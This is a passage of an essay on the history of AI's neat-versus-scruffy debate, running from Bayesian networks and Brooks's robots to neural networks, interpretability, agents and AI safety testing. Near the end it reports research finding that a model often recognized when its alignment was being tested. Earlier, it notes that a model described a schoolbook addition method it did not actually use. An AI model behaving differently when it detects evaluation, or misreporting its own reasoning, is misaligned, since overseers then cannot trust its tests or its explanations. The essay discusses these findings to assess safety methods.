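| Logic-based AI | one | written | proof | correct reasoning, human or not |
| Schank's group | many | written | demonstrations | psychology |
| Expert systems | one rule interpreter, many special rules | written | comparison with experts | performance |
| Cyc | one language, over 1,000 reasoning modules | written | few published tests | performance |
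| Brooks's robots | many small modules | written, as reactions | running the robot | performance |
| Bayesian networks | one | written at first, later also learned | both | correct reasoning |
| Hidden Markov models | one | mostly learned | shared tests | performance |

The claim of victory fits Bayesian networks best. In the late 1980s they resembled logic-based AI in nearly every respect. Experts filled in a single formalism by hand, and researchers could prove that its conclusions followed from what the experts had entered. Heckerman and Eric Horvitz promoted expert systems that follow decision theory rather than imitate an expert's reasoning, an ambition typical of the neats. But this was a victory for the probabilists, a different group of neats from the logicists. Cheeseman had argued that probability made nonmonotonic logic unnecessary too, so the logicists were among those he wanted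 to replace.

The claim fits hidden Markov models much less well, although they are the textbook's main example. Speech researchers relied on a single formalism, as logic-based AI did, but they had a different attitude toward it. A logicist wants the sentences in a program to be true, whereas Jelinek's group kept a model whose main assumption is false of English, because it could learn from data and recognized speech well. A scruffy would justify a program in the same way, even though this model is mathematical.

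For this reason, some people who wanted a formal theory of the mind didn't think they had won. According to the Jargon File's entry *neats vs. scruffies*, neats see scruffy methods as accidental successes that give no insight into how intelligence works. The linguist Noam Chomsky, whose formal grammars Schank had attacked, made a similar complaint about statistical methods in 2012. He said that approximating unanalyzed data might have practical uses but led away from understanding. He wanted researchers to find the fundamental principles first and add the complications later, much as Nilsson had argued from the example of frictionless mechanics. Norvig replied in an essay that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model is scientifically right, much as the scruffies had argued about their running programs.

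### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks's robots are the hardest to place. Brooks began building them at MIT in the mid-1980s, as an alternative to robots like SRI's Shakey, which used a stored description of its surroundings to make a plan before it moved. Brooks did without the description and the planner. He built the control system in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete, simple behavior. One of his early designs works roughly like this:

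1. The bottom layer reads the distance sensors and moves the robot away from anything close.
2. The second layer picks a new direction every so often, so that the robot wanders. It combines this direction with the first layer's calculation of where the obstacles are, and its result replaces the first layer's command to the motors.
3. The third layer looks for distant places and steers toward them, overriding the second layer's choice of direction.

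Brooks tested each layer on a real robot before he added the next. If somebody steps in front of such a robot, it turns at the next sensor reading, while Shakey would have had to correct its description and perhaps plan again. In *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (1989), Brooks and Anita Flynn proposed exploring other planets with many small robots of this kind instead of a few expensive ones.

People usually call this work scruffy because Brooks built his robots by trial and proved nothing about them. But Lenat, who is often called scruffy too, wanted to give a machine millions of written facts, while Brooks wanted to give it none. Lenat and McCarthy both thought a machine needs a stored description of the world, and Brooks disagreed. Brooks's design is also limited, because a robot that only reacts to its current sensor readings can't fetch a cup from another room unless something in it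 keeps track of where the cup is.

### Successes on the losing side

The scruffies suffered a large commercial defeat. According to Russell and Norvig, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and the chemical company Du Pont alone had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Soon afterward, many AI companies failed because they could not deliver what they promised. The neats' reputation rose partly because of this collapse, but the collapse didn't show that any particular formal theory was right.

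Scruffy methods continued to work in some areas during and after the neats' supposed hegemony. In 2002 iRobot, a company Brooks had co-founded, began selling the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that found its way around a room without a map. Wardrip-Fruin defends the older scruffy programs on the blog Grand Text Auto (2008). He thinks building large amounts of human knowledge into a program may have been poor cognitive science but was a powerful way to write. It produced convincing characters, such as ELIZA and Abelson's ideology machine, and some of the most important early experiments in generating stories. By this standard, it doesn't matter that most of the knowledge came from the programs' authors, which had been the main objection to SAM.

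Another case is a talk Norvig gave in 2016, when he was director of research at Google, described in *Knowledge Representation in Scruffy Worlds* (Poirier, 2018). His subject was the Semantic Web, a long-running project to label the information on web pages so that programs can interpret it. He asked whether "highly trained logicians" or "lightly trained webmasters" should do the labeling.

Norvig granted that logicians' detailed, carefully defined vocabularies could add the most to each page. But he reported that in practice they had attracted spam but few users, and had an error rate of 40%. Schema.org, a much looser vocabulary released in 2011, lets a webmaster mark text as, say, the name of a restaurant by adding a line of code. Its use grew more than a thousandfold in three years. Some logicians objected that its categories were too vague to reason with. For example, it has a label for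 sports teams but lets each webmaster decide whether a chess team is one.

Google was one of the companies behind Schema.org, so Norvig was not a neutral judge. His figures also measure adoption, and a widely used label may still be too vague for the inferences the logicists wanted to make. But the figures are good evidence that the looser method won in a field where the logicists had expected to do well.

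### Programs that fit both labels

Deciding who won is harder because people disagree about who was on which side. Newell and Simon often appear with McCarthy on lists of neats, but McCorduck assumed that Simon leaned toward the scruffies, because she treated the dispute as one between reasoning from premises and searching selectively through a maze. Newell and Simon's first AI program, the Logic Theorist of 1956, had a thoroughly neat subject. It proved most of the theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, but it chose its steps by rules of thumb that didn't guarantee a proof.

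Newell recalls that in those years most computer scientists expected a good program to be an algorithm, guaranteed to solve its problem. If it wasn't, they blamed the programmer for failing to analyze the problem. AI researchers claimed that a program could solve problems intelligently with rules of thumb alone, and for a short time the whole field was also called "heuristic programming". Many computer scientists would therefore have considered all of AI scruffy long before anyone in the field used the word.

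Cyc is another example. McCorduck called it "a determinedly scruffy enterprise", while Liu's obituary for the project calls it a monument to logical AI. Its staff collected facts and added special reasoners in a scruffy way, but they wrote the facts in a language based on logic. Nilsson similarly read MYCIN as a theorem prover, since it works backward from a goal as some provers do, but this reading leaves out the certainty factors, which don't come from logic.

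Some researchers were happy to be hard to classify. Patrick Hayes told Poirier in 2016 that Schank had once called him a "neat with a scruffy heart", and that he considered this a great compliment. In 1977 Hayes had argued that the choice between logic and procedures was false, because logic is a set of ideas for justifying inferences, not a style of programming. Eugene Charniak built a language that combined logic with frames. In 1995, the year of Russell and Norvig's first edition, Hayes and Kenneth Ford defended expert systems. They thought these programs were seen as failures only because people compared them with a human mind, and they urged the field to build tools that extend people's abilities instead of machines that replace people.

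### Three types instead of two

In 2021 Bernardo Gonçalves and Fabio Cozman tried to improve on the two labels by sorting researchers according to their goals:

- **Empirical scientists** want to understand intelligence and reproduce it. Their examples include Turing, Minsky and Simon.
- **System builders** want to make machines that are as autonomous as possible, with whatever techniques work. One of their examples is Norvig.
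- **Computer epistemologists**, their name for the neats, want to understand and reproduce the rational side of intelligence, with sound knowledge and sound inference. They include McCarthy, Pearl, Lenat and Feigenbaum.

This scheme usefully separates the scruffies who study minds, whom Abelson described, from those who want a program that works, whom the Jargon File describes. It also helps with the question of who won, because two of the most important winners of the 1990s belong to different types. Pearl is an epistemologist, while Jelinek, whom Gonçalves and Cozman don't discuss, would be a system builder.

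The scheme works less well for expert systems, which Gonçalves and Cozman assign to the neats. MYCIN's developers had told Suppes that they just wanted a program that performed well, which makes them system builders. As evidence that Lenat and Feigenbaum were neats, Gonçalves and Cozman quote a passage in which the two warn against premature mathematization, an unusual position for a neat. Gonçalves and Cozman also report no significant differences among the neats, although logicists and supporters of probability had disagreed for years about whether common-sense reasoning should use numbers.

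A deeper problem with classifying researchers by their goals is that those with the same goal can use opposite methods. Brooks and Jelinek both wanted machines that worked, but Brooks designed each reaction by hand and Jelinek estimated probabilities from recordings. The classification therefore has to be used alongside questions about method.

### What the labels were for

The labels lasted despite fitting so badly. Poirier argued in 2025 that researchers used them partly to come to terms with the variety of styles in their field, but also to shift legitimacy and authority toward certain designs and to mark the boundaries of symbolic AI.

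Her argument concerns the 1970s and 1980s, but it helps explain the later claim of victory. Russell and Norvig's note connects neatness with maturity, which gives mathematical work more authority than calling it a different style would. The claim also makes the change look like the result of a contest inside AI, since both neats and scruffies had belonged to the symbolic tradition. But Jelinek came from information theory, and much of the mathematics came from statistics and engineering. In 2003 Russell and Norvig themselves quoted the AI researcher David McAllester, who thought that early AI had isolated itself because inventions such as frames seemed to make much of classical theory obsolete. He thought this isolation was ending.

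Both sides also appealed to "the real world" for authority. In her earlier work, Poirier found that the phrase had come to stand for all the messiness that small test domains left out, which helped the scruffies. Russell and Norvig then listed real-world applications among the signs of the new, more rigorous AI.

The labels may still have been more than rhetoric, since Cohen found large differences between the two kinds of paper. Poirier's account explains why people used the words, not whether the words described real differences.

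Newell's 1983 history describes the change better, although it predates most of it. He distrusted two-sided disputes, which he thought usually start out vague and seldom become clearer, and he had once complained that psychologists used them as substitutes for theories. He compiled his own list of disputes from memory and warned readers that he was a partisan in some of them. But because he listed the disputes separately, readers can use the list to see which parts of a larger conflict changed and which didn't.

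In Newell's account, the early split between AI and pattern recognition combined four disputes. AI researchers chose symbols over continuous quantities, problem solving over recognition, psychology over neurophysiology, and programs that perform a task over programs that learn one. By 1995 much of AI had moved toward the pattern-recognition side on three of the four. Speech researchers worked on recognition, using continuous quantities and programs that learned, but they had not turned to neurophysiology, since nobody thought hidden Markov models described the brain.

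According to Newell's history, computer scientists in the 1950s commonly measured the size of a computation by its number of multiplications, and AI researchers were proud that their programs contained none. By the 1990s, a speech recognizer spent much of its time multiplying probabilities or, equivalently, adding their logarithms. Mathematical methods had won, but much of the mathematics was of a kind that AI's founders had left to other departments.

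### General intelligence

The original dispute was about general intelligence, and neither side had achieved it when McCorduck wrote of a hegemony. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, quotes Minsky telling an interviewer in the late 1990s that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Minsky had a stake in this view because he had long argued that no single method would be enough, but the programs of the time support him. Pathfinder covered only lymph nodes, and a recognizer trained on speech could not label the words in a newspaper.

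The neats had a partial answer, because their mathematics was much more general than the programs. The same theory of hidden Markov models was used to recognize speech and to label nouns and verbs, and Bayesian networks could represent almost any subject with a limited number of variables. This generality was part of what McCarthy had hoped to get from logic. But for each new task, researchers still had to choose the variables or states, collect data or question experts, and build another program.

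## Are neural networks neat or scruffy?

Researchers who used hidden Markov models had to choose the states for each new task. With a neural network, they can rely more on training data and less on such choices. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. Most units then apply a nonlinear function to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero, before passing it on. Without this step, many layers of units could do no more than a single layer.

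### One step of training

Suppose a unit has inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.25. Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, but the correct answer is 2. The loss, which measures the error, is the square of the difference, so it is 1. Gradient descent lowers the loss as follows:

1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2. It is negative, so a slightly larger output would reduce the loss.
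2. Multiplying this by each input gives the slope for each weight: −2 × 1 = −2 and −2 × 2 = −4. These two numbers are the gradient.
3. The program subtracts a small fraction of each slope from its weight. With a fraction of 0.05, called the learning rate, the weights become 0.6 and 0.45.
4. The output is now 0.6 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.5, and the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.25.

The rule fits on one line: new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient. The result depends heavily on the learning rate. At 0.3, the same unit overshoots, and the loss rises to 4, then 16.

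Backpropagation extends this to earlier layers. Suppose the first input came from another unit, which multiplied its own input of 4 by a weight of 0.25. Raising this unit's output by 1 raises the final output by 0.5, so the slope for the unit is −2 × 0.5 = −1, and the slope for its weight is −1 × 4 = −4. The program works back through the network, reusing the slopes it already has. Finding the slope for every weight this way takes only as much computation as a few ordinary runs, whereas testing a billion weights one at a time would take a billion runs.

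### Neat mathematics, scruffy behavior

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986, though others had found it earlier. Connectionism then looked neat because researchers could apply one mathematical rule to any task with enough examples. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg used the rule to train NETtalk, which learned to read English aloud. After training on about 1,000 words of a child's speech, it chose the right sound for 95% of the letters in that text and 78% in new text. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had not given it rules of pronunciation, and nobody could simply read such rules from its 18,629 weights.

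In the 1996 thread by Engelson and colleagues, Aaron Sloman called it a strange twist that connectionists used neat mathematics to design networks whose behavior on non-trivial problems was "pretty scruffy and hard to understand". Minsky had considered this opacity the networks' worst problem.

Neural networks also had weaker mathematical guarantees than a logicist's theorems provided. Gradient descent can settle at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights helps, even though a much better set of weights exists elsewhere. Some rival methods of the 1990s had a loss with only one minimum, so their users could prove that training would find it.

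### The alchemy dispute

The rule changed little over the next 25 years. Koch and Peterson credit the rise of neural networks after 2012 to data and computing power, not to a major intellectual advance. By 2017 some researchers were uneasy about how little they understood. That December, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at the NIPS conference for work he had done with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017).

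One of the talk's examples was a two-layer linear network, about the simplest deep network possible. The correct outputs depended on some combinations of inputs 10²⁰ times more strongly than on others. Gradient descent made quick progress, then nearly stopped before reaching a minimum. Critics thought the ratio was unrealistic, but Rahimi and Recht report similar behavior with a ratio of 10⁵ in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017).

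They had also collected cases in which a tiny change in the software ruined training. One was an ordinary bug of their own, in which a new rounding procedure turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and made the program divide by zero. Two other cases were valid, and in both, the order in which the computer added numbers changed where training ended. Order can matter because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

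The third complaint concerned batch normalization, which most networks of the time used. It rescales a unit's values across each small batch of training examples so that they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Its inventors thought it worked because it kept each layer's inputs stable while earlier layers changed. Rahimi and Recht admired the technique but thought nobody really understood it.

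In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, published a few months later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the accepted explanation that batch normalization works by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained an image classifier with batch normalization and then added random noise after it, with a different average and spread at every step. The noise made each layer's inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than one with none, so stability could not be the reason.

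Santurkar and colleagues found that batch normalization instead makes the loss smoother. A gradient shows only which way is downhill from the current weights. With batch normalization, that direction stayed reliable over a longer step, so the program could use a higher learning rate without overshooting. Other ways of rescaling the values had a similar effect even though they made the inputs less stable.

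Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, found the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory was dangerous because it had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, in favor of methods with guarantees. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

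Batch normalization supports LeCun on the order of events, since it was widely used for about three years before anyone properly tested the explanation for it. But his list of inventions is selective. It includes radio, which came before information theory but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory had predicted electromagnetic waves.

The two sides were also closer than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers learn what experts knew by intuition. Rahimi and Recht likewise defined rigor more as better experiments than as additional theory. Cohen had made much the same demand of both neats and scruffies in 1991. In a later paper, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and others recommended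 removing parts of a new program one at a time to see which matter.

Rahimi and Recht noted that practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it. A faster training method may then do worse on new data, because people chose the design to suit the old method. This weakens the claim that a single neat rule is responsible for the success of neural networks, since finding networks that the rule works on takes a great deal of trial and error.

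### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, took a longer view of the same success. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that can use more and more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. His cases were:

| Task | What researchers built in | What did better |
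|---|---|---|
| Chess | the special structure of the game | deep search on special hardware |
| Go | knowledge that reduced the need for search | search, plus learning from games against itself |
| Speech | words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | hidden Markov models, then neural networks |
| Vision | edges, simple solids and hand-designed features | neural networks with few built-in assumptions |

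Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing. Suppose a hand-written rule improves a program as much as four times the computing power would. If the price halves every two years, then after four years anyone can buy four times the computing power for the original price and get the same improvement without the rule. The rule still helps, but Sutton thinks built-in knowledge also complicates a program and makes it harder for the program to use more computing power. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers like their own ideas about a subject and resist giving them up.

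Two of Sutton's cases support his argument less well than he suggests. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine up to 200 million positions a second, but judged them by about 8,000 features its builders had chosen. AlphaZero, which fits his argument better, learned chess from the rules alone twenty years later and beat one of the best conventional programs. In DARPA's speech program of the 1970s, the winner was Harpy, whose builders wrote its grammar by hand, though Sutton writes as if statistical methods won. Hidden Markov models, which are statistical, prevailed only in the late 1980s.

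Rodney Brooks disagreed with Sutton, even though his own robots had no stored description of the world. Within days, he replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. His main example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image because its designers know that an object can appear anywhere. In an image of 200 × 200 pixels, one detector that looks at 3 × 3 pixels has nine weights. Learning a separate copy for each position would require about 360,000 weights.

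Brooks also thought that such networks lacked knowledge they needed. One of them classified a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. Brooks thought that collecting and labeling enough images to correct the error would be another way of building in knowledge.

Later evidence favors Sutton on the first example. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained image classifiers without convolution. These did worse than convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images but slightly better when trained on 300 million. Built-in knowledge evidently made up for a lack of data and became less useful as the data grew. This doesn't resolve Brooks's complaint about cost, since few laboratories could afford to train on that scale.

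His point about data applies even more strongly to language models. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, points out that a chess program can generate any number of games, but people have to write text. Developers also select training text to raise scores on particular tests, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. Sutton partly agrees. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Richard Sutton*, that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects programs that learn from their own experience to replace them.

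The lesson therefore holds better for researchers' theories than for human knowledge in general. Cyc's staff had to put each fact into a formal language, while language models learn from sentences that people wrote for one another. Developers no longer have to work out which facts a model needs, but they still depend on the knowledge of the millions of people who wrote its training text.

### Biologists and physicists of trained networks

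Sutton also concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build only the methods that discover those contents. The code for such a method can be much smaller than what it learns. In nanoGPT, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, about 600 lines of code, on top of a standard library, can train a copy of the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, which has 124 million weights.

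Some researchers study trained networks as biologists study organisms. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They compared training to evolution, which has simple basic principles but produces intricate organisms. Single units in the model respond to many unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate it using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They then traced which features influenced the answer to a question, and checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

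For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found features for Dallas that activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Addition was less orderly. To add 36 and 59, the model works along two paths at once:

- One path handles rough sizes. A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a total near 92.
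- The other path handles only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5.

Together, these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. SHRDLU's explanations came from the same record of goals that had guided its actions, but a language model learns to explain addition separately from learning to add.

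The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that wasn't an arithmetic problem. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Nobody designed this feature or decided where the model should use it. Its reuse fits Minsky's picture of a mind made of many reusable parts. However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The rest of the model may be less orderly, or their tools may just be less suited to it.

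Other researchers look for general laws, as physicists do. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a "learning mechanics". They note that researchers know the exact training rule and can record every weight at every step. Training is hard to understand because it is complex. Physicists deal with complexity by predicting totals and averages, such as the pressure of a gas, without following each molecule.

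One of their examples helps explain Rahimi and Recht's stalled network. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for networks without bends, under some simplifying assumptions. They found that such a network learns the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first. The time each takes is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, so a relationship 100,000 times weaker than another takes about 100,000 times as long. In the talk's example, gradient descent was still making progress but would have taken impractically long to finish.

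Large models also follow laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls by about 11% with each tenfold increase in computation, provided the computation is used efficiently. This helps companies decide how large a model to train, but it doesn't predict whether the model can add 36 and 59, or how it would do so. Simon and colleagues concede that practitioners still find most training methods by trial and error and make little use of theory in their daily work.

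Neats had hoped that a short theory of intelligence would also let them prove what an intelligent program would do. Large language models show that a short theory is possible without such proofs. Training one architecture on a great deal of text with a simple rule produces a program that can translate, write code and answer questions about medicine, but knowing the rule explains little about how the program does any of these. Minsky's scruffy account of the mind as many mechanisms is a fair description of what researchers find inside the program, except that people didn't have to design the mechanisms.

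### Agents and proof checkers

Developers have meanwhile built new structures by hand around the trained network. One such structure is the agent, a program that runs a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools. To fix a bug, for example, the agent gives the model instructions and the code, and the model writes a command to run the tests. Ordinary software carries out the command, and the agent adds the results to the text for the model's next turn. When the text gets too long, the agent replaces part of it with a summary.

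Karpathy calls the work of choosing this text "context engineering" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It covers task descriptions, examples, tools and a record of earlier steps, and Karpathy considers it partly an art that relies on intuition about how models behave. This is scruffy work in the old sense, because developers combine whatever helps and judge the result by running the agent. It also achieves part of what McCarthy wanted from his 1958 advice taker, since anyone can improve the program's behavior by typing a sentence. But McCarthy expected the program to deduce the sentence's consequences, and a language model may fail to act on the sentence.

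Mathematics combines the two styles more strictly. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions, so it doesn't matter how anyone found the proof. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that on October 18, 2026, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version followed the next day, and OpenAI published both on October 26. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle.

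The theorem provers of the 1960s could check every step of a proof, but they had no good way to choose which steps to try. A trained network can now choose them, though nobody can fully explain how, and a proof checker rejects any invalid steps.

Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A careless translation of a conjecture could therefore produce a different statement, and Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement.

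### Guarantees or tests?

Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but not for systems that society depends on. People who want those systems to be safe can try to prove that they are, or test them.

Researchers have proved some properties of small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford studied networks with 300 hidden units each, built for an experimental system that warns pilots of collisions. They proved, for example, that the networks they checked would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching within a certain range of distances. They also showed that checking such properties is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network, and language models have billions of weights.

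*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Stuart Russell and others, proposes a way around this. People would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier would then have to certify that the AI system meets the specification. In some versions, the verifier can check each proposed action instead of the network, much as Lean checks a proof.

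Suppose an AI system recommends insulin doses. In its world model, each unit lowers a patient's blood sugar by at most 50 points, and the specification requires the level to stay above 70. If the patient starts at 180, the verifier can approve two units, because 180 − 2 × 50 = 80, and reject three. But if the patient goes for a run that lowers the level by 30 more points, it can fall to 50, even though the proof was correct.

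The main objection to guarantees is that they are only as reliable as the world model, and logicists spent decades failing to write down even what happens when a robot pushes a box. Supporters can reply that the model may include wide margins for what people don't know, and that other experts can inspect it, which they can't usefully do with a billion weights. This reply is persuasive for a narrow device like an insulin pump, but much less so for a general assistant, because nobody knows how to specify in advance every acceptable effect of advice on any subject.

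Testing requires no such theory. Developers run the model on many cases, including some designed to provoke bad behavior, and count the failures. But rare failures are hard to rule out this way. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, developers would need about three million tests without a failure, and a service with a billion conversations could still have up to 1,000 failures.

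The more serious objection is that this calculation assumes the tests resemble actual use. A set of ordinary photographs would probably not include a stop sign with tape on it. A language model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a safety organization, reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognized when its alignment was being tested. Good behavior in a test the model recognizes is weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

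Studying the inside of a model could help, because a dangerous mechanism might be visible before it causes harm. But methods that explain a quarter of prompts can't show that no such mechanism exists. The kind of laws Simon and colleagues want would not be enough either, because they predict average behavior, and a rare failure may hardly affect the average. Developers can already ask for a proof when an AI system writes a small program with an exact specification. For open-ended conversation, which has no such specification, they still rely mainly on tests.
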